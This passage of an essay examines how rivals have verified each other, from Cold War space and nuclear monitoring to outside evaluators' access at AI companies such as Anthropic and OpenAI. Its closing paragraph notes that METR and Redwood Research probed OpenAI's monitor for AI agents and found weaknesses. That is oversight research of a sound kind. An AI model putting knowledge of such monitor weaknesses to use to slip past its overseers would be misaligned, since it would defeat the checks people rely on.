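The flight did little to reduce competition, even in space. The Soviet Union was still testing its giant Moon rocket in November 1972, six months after the agreement, without telling the Americans. In February 1976, seven months after the docking, it approved a shuttle called Buran, largely because its military feared how the United States might use its own shuttle. The two countries discussed docking the American shuttle with a Salyut station, but the talks faded as relations worsened. In 1982 the Reagan administration let the space agreement lapse in response to martial law in Poland.

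The timing suggests that joint flights were more a result of better relations than a cause. Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first nuclear arms agreements at the same summit as the space agreement. NASA says that by the mid-1970s the United States had "won" the race and that relations were thawing. The next joint flights came only after the Soviet Union dissolved. American shuttles docked nine times with the Russian station Mir between 1995 and 1998, and seven American astronauts lived on board.

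But the two countries did not need better relations to cooperate in ways that required little of either side and revealed little. Dryden and Blagonravov reached their agreement in the middle of the race, and it survived the Cuban missile crisis.

Better evidence that a joint programme can change a government's behaviour comes from 1993. Russia had promised to teach India how to build powerful rocket engines, which the United States feared could help India build missiles. American officials imposed sanctions and made Russia's place in a new space station and $400 million for the Mir flights depend partly on Russia limiting its missile exports. Russia then agreed to sell India finished engines without the technology to make them. The joint programme helped because the Americans could withhold something Russia badly needed, and the astronauts' friendships mattered little.

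With the International Space Station, whose first piece went up in 1998, NASA took the risk it had refused in 1964. Russian engines help keep the station in orbit, and American equipment supplies much of its power. Between the shuttle's retirement in 2011 and 2020, American astronauts could reach it only in seats that NASA bought on Russian Soyuz capsules. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. American and Russian crews kept flying together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

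Neither the United States nor Russia could easily run the International Space Station alone, so leaving would have hurt whichever one left. This dependence protected their cooperation on the station, but not the rest of their relationship, or even their other dealings in space. Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test endangered its own cosmonauts on the station as well as the Americans.

The docking design outlasted the political conditions of 1975. Syromyatnikov's team developed a successor with two identical halves, and the shuttles used a version of it to dock with Mir. Hackaday's *The Apollo Soyuz Legacy Lives On Fifty Years Later* (2025) notes that a later version still holds parts of the International Space Station together.

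### The United States and China

China has never taken part in the International Space Station. In April 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without specific permission. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the law, wanted to stop China from stealing technology and objected to its treatment of its citizens. Congress has since renewed the restriction, and later versions let NASA go ahead if it gives Congress advance notice and the FBI certifies that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. NASA may also take part in multinational projects and meetings.

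The Chinese government approved a plan leading to its own space station in 1992, before the law was passed, and completed the station in 2022. The law therefore did not cause China to build the station, though critics sometimes suggest it did. But it has made even modest exchanges slow. NASA got clearance to observe the landing site of a Chinese probe on the far side of the Moon in 2019, and in 2021 the two agencies exchanged data to keep their spacecraft from colliding around Mars. In 2025 China agreed to lend Moon rocks to two American universities. Like the work of Dryden and Blagonravov, these exchanges are useful to both sides and leave each programme's plans unchanged.

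The United States and China both now intend to put people on the Moon. In April 2026, four astronauts flew around it on NASA's Artemis II mission, the first people to travel that far since 1972. NASA was by then planning the program's first landing for 2028. China has tested its lander, capsule and rocket, and aims to land astronauts by 2030. American officials call this a race.

Prestige is again a large part of the prize, but this time useful sites may be at stake too. Both countries are interested in the Moon's south pole, where a few high places get sunlight most of the time and nearby craters may hold ice. The Outer Space Treaty forbids anyone to claim this territory, but a base could still make the best sites hard for others to use. Those sites would be harder to share than the credit for a first landing.

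Rescue would be an easier place for the United States and China to start cooperating, as it was for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972. China's space station uses docking gear that closely resembles the later Soviet design, so engineers would have fewer differences to reconcile than the builders of Apollo and Soyuz did. Under current law, NASA would need clearance before working directly with China on this.

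## What can a third party do that rivals cannot?

The third parties that helped nuclear rivals were usually the rivals' own scientists, inspectors or managers rather than neutral outsiders. They worked under rules that made them more useful to the other side than a diplomat would have been. They could sometimes establish facts, pass on arguments or enter places that governments could not, but they could seldom make anyone act on what they found.

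### The Conference of Experts

By 1958, the United States wanted a working system for detecting nuclear tests before it would sign a ban, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study detection together. In a letter to Khrushchev, he called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviets took the proposal to mean a treaty would follow, while the Americans thought the talks would show whether one was possible.

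Experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva that July and August. They had the most trouble with underground tests, which they distinguished from earthquakes mainly by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station should first record an upward movement, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should first record a downward one. The experts wanted at least five stations to record each tremor clearly.

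The size of the network therefore depended on how small a test it had to detect. The Americans calculated that identifying nearly all tremors as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Both sides accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land, which they expected to identify 90% of tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to investigate the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 sites a year and the Americans at 100.

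The Soviets made real concessions during the conference. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account of it, describes how they first claimed that microphones could detect explosions at very long range. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements from actual tests, which showed much shorter ranges, and the Soviets accepted the measurements. They even agreed that aircraft could collect radioactive debris over Soviet territory, as long as the aircraft were Soviet and the foreigners on board only observed.

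But the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, American seismologists concluded that what the experts had written about five-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kilotons.

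For months, Soviet diplomats refused to consider the new data. When scientists from both sides met again in November 1959, they disagreed about almost everything, including the formula relating a test's yield to its seismic magnitude.

- American formula: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet formula: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas differ by only 0.1 at 22 kilotons, the size of one of the October tests, but by 0.55 at one kiloton. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this gap greatly changed how many of them a monitoring network would have to rule out. The Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide to be at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, and the Soviets expected 3,000. The two sides disagreed most about small explosions, which a cheat would be most likely to use.

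The Americans also presented a theory that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets dismissed it as speculation. Later experiments showed that the effect was real but smaller. *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) reports that the signal was about 60 times weaker in an American test in 1966 and about 30 times weaker in a Soviet test in 1976.

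Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found no sign that the Soviet scientists argued in bad faith or that American officials had told the American scientists to disagree. Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, defended the cavity theory alongside a physicist who opposed one. But on each disputed point, every scientist took his own country's side. The evidence was thin enough to support either reading, and all the experts belonged to one delegation or the other.

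The conference's figures were too optimistic, but its main conclusion was right. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. With the network, they could have done about ten times better. The experts might have protected their conclusion by calling the figures provisional and agreeing how to revise them after the next test. Instead, the Soviet delegation treated the report as binding, and American critics saw its errors as a reason to distrust the whole idea.

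### Pugwash and missile defence

From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Because participants did not speak for their governments, they could consider ideas that their governments had not approved. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos.

In the 1960s, American scientists used these meetings to argue against anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles. If one side built a large defence, the other could build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it. A defence would also work best against an enemy whose forces had already been hit, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first. The 1972 treaty limited each country to two defended sites, and the two governments later reduced this to one.

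*Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) gives Pugwash and a smaller American-Soviet study group much of the credit for changing the Soviet position. *Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista) makes a similar case from Russian archives and interviews. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (Rani) checks each step of Evangelista's argument and finds weaker evidence for the steps closer to the Kremlin.

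There is good evidence that the meetings changed scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal talks. Two Americans who met him before and after the talks thought they were the reason. It is harder to show that such scientists persuaded Soviet leaders. They had the connections to do so, but very few direct appeals are on record. Soviet officials did start using the American argument, though perhaps only because it was a convenient way to talk to Americans.

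Soviet leaders might have accepted the limits on missile defence even without Pugwash. American officials were making the same argument, and Leonid Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement. If his advisers had already decided that missile defence would not work, he gave up little by limiting it. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's, which is that the leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed a reason to give it up. Rani also thinks that the 1972 limits on offensive missiles probably did more to slow the arms race than the limits on missile defence, and that Pugwash had little or no influence on the offensive limits.

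The scientists' contacts may have mattered more in the 1980s. After President Reagan announced a large missile-defence programme in March 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about such defences. The Americans had not. Frank von Hippel, the physicist who chaired the federation, recounts in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) that the American physicist Richard Garwin explained the weaknesses of the American plans to the Soviets. In 1984 a Soviet group recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a matching programme. Over the next few years, Gorbachev phased out most of the Soviet missile-defence projects he had inherited.

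Von Hippel took part in these events and may overrate their importance, and the Soviet Union was short of money anyway. But it is plausible that a rival could learn more from a project's domestic critics than from the government that announced it, since the government has good reason to make the project sound impressive.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration objected that nobody could verify a halt. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation could try to verify it. Three candidates sent people to a workshop in Moscow the following May. The US Geological Survey would have needed the administration's permission, and an international group of parliamentarians would go ahead only if the United States joined the halt. The third candidate,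 an American environmental group called the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), didn't have to wait for either government to change its policy.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and on 9 July 1986 seismologists from three American universities set up the first of three stations near the main Soviet test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) explains that Americans and Soviets were to run the stations together, and that private foundations paid most of the American share of the cost.

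Moving quickly proved important. When Velikhov told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making committee, about the project, many members disliked opening the country to Americans without getting anything in return. Gorbachev wondered whether to let it continue. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied that the Americans were already there.

The seismologists measured background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which was the information missing from the dispute over whether Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons. Two of the seismologists, Priestley and Walter, later helped estimate the size of the Soviet explosion in the Joint Verification Experiment.

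Both governments restricted the project. The Soviets let the Americans choose locations near the test site but not enter it. The American government was stricter with the Soviet seismologists who were supposed to set up matching stations around the Nevada site. According to a 1986 NRDC statement, they could visit the proposed locations only if they agreed to watch a nuclear explosion in Nevada. The Soviet government considered this irrelevant to a complete test ban and refused. Amramina and Pilipenko write that Soviet scientists had to choose the locations without entering Nevada.

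When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it told the Americans to switch off their equipment during each test. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reports that the NRDC had unsuccessfully asked Gorbachev for permission to keep recording. The stations could help confirm that the Soviets were not testing, but could not measure the tests once they resumed. The seismologists worked on terms that their host could change, as do the evaluators to whom AI companies now give access.

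The House of Representatives called for a joint one-year halt if the Soviets accepted inspections, but the administration resisted. Von Hippel argues that after the project, verification no longer looked like a problem that would make a ban impossible. That may have helped bring about the American moratorium of 1992, though much else had changed by then.

### Inspectors who could only check the books

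The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The original American plan of 1946 proposed a far more powerful authority that would have owned the dangerous plants itself.

The IAEA works much like an auditor. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 50 and ships out 60, it should have 90 left. Inspectors compare the plant's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. If they find 88 kilograms, somebody may have taken two, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Small errors matter at a large plant because the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that is only 1% of the output of a plant that produces 800 kilograms a year.

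This kind of audit can detect when declared material goes missing, but it cannot detect material that was never declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, as the Washington Institute notes, appeared to comply fully while it was secretly developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors checked only the sites that Iraq declared. Many officials believed, probably wrongly, that the IAEA had no legal right to look for others.

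The IAEA uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let inspectors in. The inspectors knew very little when they arrived. According to an IAEA account of the inspections, governments held most of the useful intelligence and passed on edited versions of it. Iraq also hid and destroyed evidence. It did not admit until October 1991 that it had built its Al Atheer site partly for weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Although the inspectors had the backing of a victorious army, they did not get a fuller picture until 1995, when Iraq revealed much more after General Hussein Kamel defected.

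The IAEA then began a reform called Programme 93+2. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the agency could introduce some of the changes immediately, but others required a new legal agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples. But accepting it is voluntary, and a government with a secret programme has the least reason to do so.

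Detection alone did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. Its declaration of nuclear material contained discrepancies, and in 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection to resolve them. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. Only governments could pressure it to allow the inspection, and none managed to stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

Inspections are easier when a government wants to prove that it has disarmed. South Africa, for example, announced in 1993 that it had built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, has published an inspector's account of the case.

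### Neighbours who check each other

Argentina and Brazil found another way to choose inspectors. Both had advanced nuclear programmes, and their presidents began improving relations in the mid-1980s. In July 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that both countries used all their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The agency has inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

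Most of the inspectors work for nuclear authorities and other official bodies at home and join the agency only for the length of an inspection, according to *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures* (1997). ABACC's *Annual Report 2016* (2017) lists 50 Argentine inspectors and 43 Brazilian ones. The agency's 12 permanent professionals are split evenly between the two countries, and the top job alternates between them every year.

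Inspectors from a neighboring country understand the technology and have a reason to inspect carefully. They also have a reason not to abuse their access, because the other country's inspectors will soon visit their own country's plants. This eases the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets, since each country reveals about as much as it gets to see.

The IAEA also inspects both countries, because two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's cheating. ABACC came after several years of friendlier relations, so it is better evidence that mutual inspection can preserve trust than that it can create it.

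### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 treaty on missile defence also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates met in private to discuss each side's complaints about violations. It had no neutral members and could not impose a decision. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes it as particularly active under President Carter. In Reagan's first term, his administration gave the commission a much smaller role, and public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder.

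The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide interceptors over its own territory. In July 1983 the Americans detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. A press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, recounts that the American commissioner asked his Soviet counterpart to halt construction while they settled the matter. The Soviet commissioner refused and called the charge groundless. His government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

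Soviet officials knew the Americans were right about the radar. In an internal note, Katayev (1986) acknowledged that it broke the treaty because its antenna faced inward. In 1987, Velikhov arranged for the NRDC to bring members of Congress and journalists to see it. In August 1988, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, a senior Soviet arms official admitted to an American counterpart over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place. The Soviet government offered to dismantle it that year.

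The Soviet Union had strong reasons to give way, none of which came from the commission. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes an American warning that there would be no further agreements on strategic arms until the Soviets corrected the violation. Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, adds that the Soviets wanted to keep the United States in the 1972 treaty, which stood in the way of Reagan's missile-defence plans. The commission gave the Americans a place to raise their complaints for five years, but the Soviets gave way when the radar put at risk something they valued more.

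### Rival utilities and a shared reputation

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the flow of cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio and operators had made a similar mistake, but nobody had made sure other plants learned from it.

American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. It collects incident reports and warns other plants about them. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it also inspects each plant about every two years with teams that include people from other utilities. Some help is less formal. When the River Bend plant in Louisiana wanted advice, an engineer from Exelon, a competitor of its owner, spent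 a week there.

INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit mistakes. But it also rates each plant's performance, and the rating affects what the company pays for insurance, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. If managers don't fix a problem, INPO can take it to the company's board. Executives have lost their jobs because of this pressure, which can also lead to a shutdown. Some members resisted for the first five years, until a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority.

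Utilities put up with this because an accident at one plant could hurt them all, a dependence reflected in the title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*. The commentator Devanney emphasises the financial pressure. American law requires every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any plant, and a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

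Suppose there are 27 companies, the number of INPO members according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and one of them can save 1 unit of money by cutting maintenance. The cut adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost that company 60 and each of the others 20. The company's expected loss is 0.6, so it still gains 0.4 overall. The other 26 have a combined expected loss of 5.2. They would gladly pay for inspectors to catch the cut, and raising the company's insurance premium by 0.5 would make the cut unprofitable.

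In 1979 most of these utilities were regulated monopolies in their own territories, so a utility that helped another run a safer plant did not lose customers to it. Many competitors lack this advantage.

INPO has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that they had not set it up to replace the regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for oil companies. The commission's co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that the institute would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

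Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement in safety came from INPO. The confidentiality that helps inspectors also keeps the public from judging their work. Retire Nine Mile One (1990), a citizens' coalition worried about a plant in New York, complained to a senator about the role of INPO, which the utilities paid for.

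INPO now has to persuade companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant. A startup benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it pays for inspections, so the older companies' shared interest in safety may not be enough to persuade it to join.

### Who acts on the findings?

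Access and expertise made these bodies credible, but their findings changed behaviour only when someone with power had a reason to use them. Garwin's criticisms of missile defence were useful to a Soviet leader who wanted to avoid an expensive programme. The seismic stations gave Congress an argument against a president who wanted to keep testing. The person or institution with power need not be the rival, and one in the developer's own country may be easier to find. INPO cannot punish a careless utility, but an insurer can charge the utility more, its board can replace the managers, and the NRC can shut down the plant.

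## What can outsiders see of an AI developer's progress?

Outsiders can see the buildings where companies train AI models, often within months of their opening, and can test a model once its developer releases it. They learn much less about the models a company keeps for its own use, or about how it trains them. Even the companies can only roughly estimate some of what outsiders would most like to know, such as how much AI now speeds up AI research.

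### Data centres from above

Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which give off a lot of heat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore uses data centres' cooling equipment to estimate their computing capacity. It examines the equipment in satellite photographs to work out how much power the chips could be using, then combines that estimate with what is known about which chips the owner has.

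Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 a crane stood over one of the new buildings, and no vapour was rising from its cooling towers. By 12 May cars were parked in front and the building's fans were turning, which leaves coloured smears in satellite images. Epoch AI counted the building as operational from that date, although it could have started at any time in the previous ten weeks. Another building was running by 18 August, which doubled the estimate for the site.

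The estimate of 6 November 2026 therefore rests on photographs from August. It puts the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents, a unit that compares chips with Nvidia's H100 by how many operations they can perform per second. Part of the calculation depends on things satellites can't photograph, such as how many racks are occupied. Epoch AI assumes about 76%, a figure reported for the whole district.

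Outsiders can also use photographs to estimate, to some extent, a site's future computing capacity. Only one new building was under construction in August, and such buildings take about two years to finish, so Epoch AI expects the site to reach about 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An error of a few months or a few tens of thousands of chips would not change that comparison much. Outsiders can now use commercial satellites to monitor very large data centres, roughly as the United States used Corona satellites to monitor Soviet missile launchers.

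But nobody can tell from the 7% figure whose models run at Horinger, how capable they are, or whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of customer. A developer can also spread its work over several sites. National totals are much less certain than the estimate for Horinger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count of more than 1,000 facilities comes to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026.

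### Whose chips are they?

A particular developer's computing power is harder to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies, so a chip maker's sales records would not show how much each of them uses.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts instead from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides this among the kinds of chip that Nvidia had been selling, allowing for a delay of six weeks to six months between a chip's sale and its first use. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 1.25 and 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

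The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. The memo still puts Anthropic at about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, even though Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if its chips were cheaper. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, so Epoch AI could not quite rule out that the two companies had equal capacity.

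Governments can demand information that researchers cannot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing unless companies that rent out chips have to identify their users, under rules similar to the "know your customer" rules for banks. It also expresses hope that the government already has a credible secret estimate.

### Models before and after release

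Anyone with an account, including a rival, can test a model on the day its developer releases it. Most comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The leading models now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, so those benchmarks can no longer show which model is better.

A few outsiders can examine a model before its release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had ten business days to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

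Companies also use unreleased models internally, including some they never release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that once Anthropic's internal models are included, one can no longer argue that its models made one sudden jump in 2026 and otherwise improved at the old rate. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue this.

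METR could include those models because Anthropic gave it their benchmark scores. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own test results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough delay in seeing a rival's progress can make pacing impossible. Here the developer chooses the length of the delay, which may be indefinite for an AI model it never releases.

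Training methods are even harder to see, unless the developer publishes them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, could catalogue 36 innovations in the training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because Meta and DeepSeek had described their methods in detail. Anthropic does not describe Claude's training in such detail. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives training information as an example of what the company keeps private for commercial reasons. Rivals may learn some of this information by hiring each other's staff, but they can't be sure what they have missed.

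### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, a company with a slightly better model could use it to extend its lead. The size of this effect matters a great deal to rivals, but it is difficult to measure even from inside the company. Asking staff doesn't work well. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that used a staff survey and found the survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. People also misjudge their own speed. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. METR (2026) found that later trials became unreliable because many programmers would no longer take part, or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

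METR got a much closer look at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. It did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during or before this period and had declined it.

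In its November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look bigger. Across all developers' models, METR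 found that scores rose only 1.4 times as fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Staff could be that much faster without the models improving 12 times faster, because a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the experiment to run, and it may still fail.

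Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what was missing: important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is believable, since a competitor would gain a lot from knowing what holds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic faced a commercial form of the transparency-security trade-off that makes arms inspections hard to agree on. But only METR and Anthropic know whether the redactions were wider than necessary.

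METR could still say where the redactions mattered, and it used its access to correct a public impression. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this about three months after the original report.

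Findings like this usually lose some detail before they reach a rival or a legislator. AP (2026) summarized this one as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower. It covered only tasks that can be clearly specified and graded, and nobody knows how far those gains carry over to open-ended work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

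An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company's internal systems as an employee. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving such access to a team from METR. Six METR staff have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

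OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within a scope it agreed with the company.

The terms have changed quickly, and they differ mainly in how much control the company has over what the evaluators publish.

| Work | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do to the report |
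|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | Edit it, with METR's approval of the final text |
| METR on misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information |
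| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| Four organisations embedded at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Giving up the veto is a real concession, because it means Anthropic cannot bury a report it dislikes. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) treats it as the main point of the arrangement. But the November assessment shows how much a company can withhold without a veto. METR's right to disclose that redactions happened, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, may be just as important, because readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

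METR also acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. Nuclear inspectors can lose access too, but refusing them access usually breaches a treaty, whereas METR's access depends on agreements that each company made voluntarily.

The arrangements could help rivals as well as the public. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It could in principle tell each company whether the others were keeping to a common standard without revealing their methods. No arrangement announced so far includes this role.

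### How much effort goes into safety?

Outsiders can easily read a company's published safety policy, but they have much more trouble finding out how much work supports it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures as an example. Using ratings from its own models, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

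Someone outside the company would have to confirm such figures before a rival could rely on them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even a confirmed figure would depend on what the company counted as safety, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and a better product.

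Testing whether the precautions work may be more informative. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in use, though METR has not verified this.

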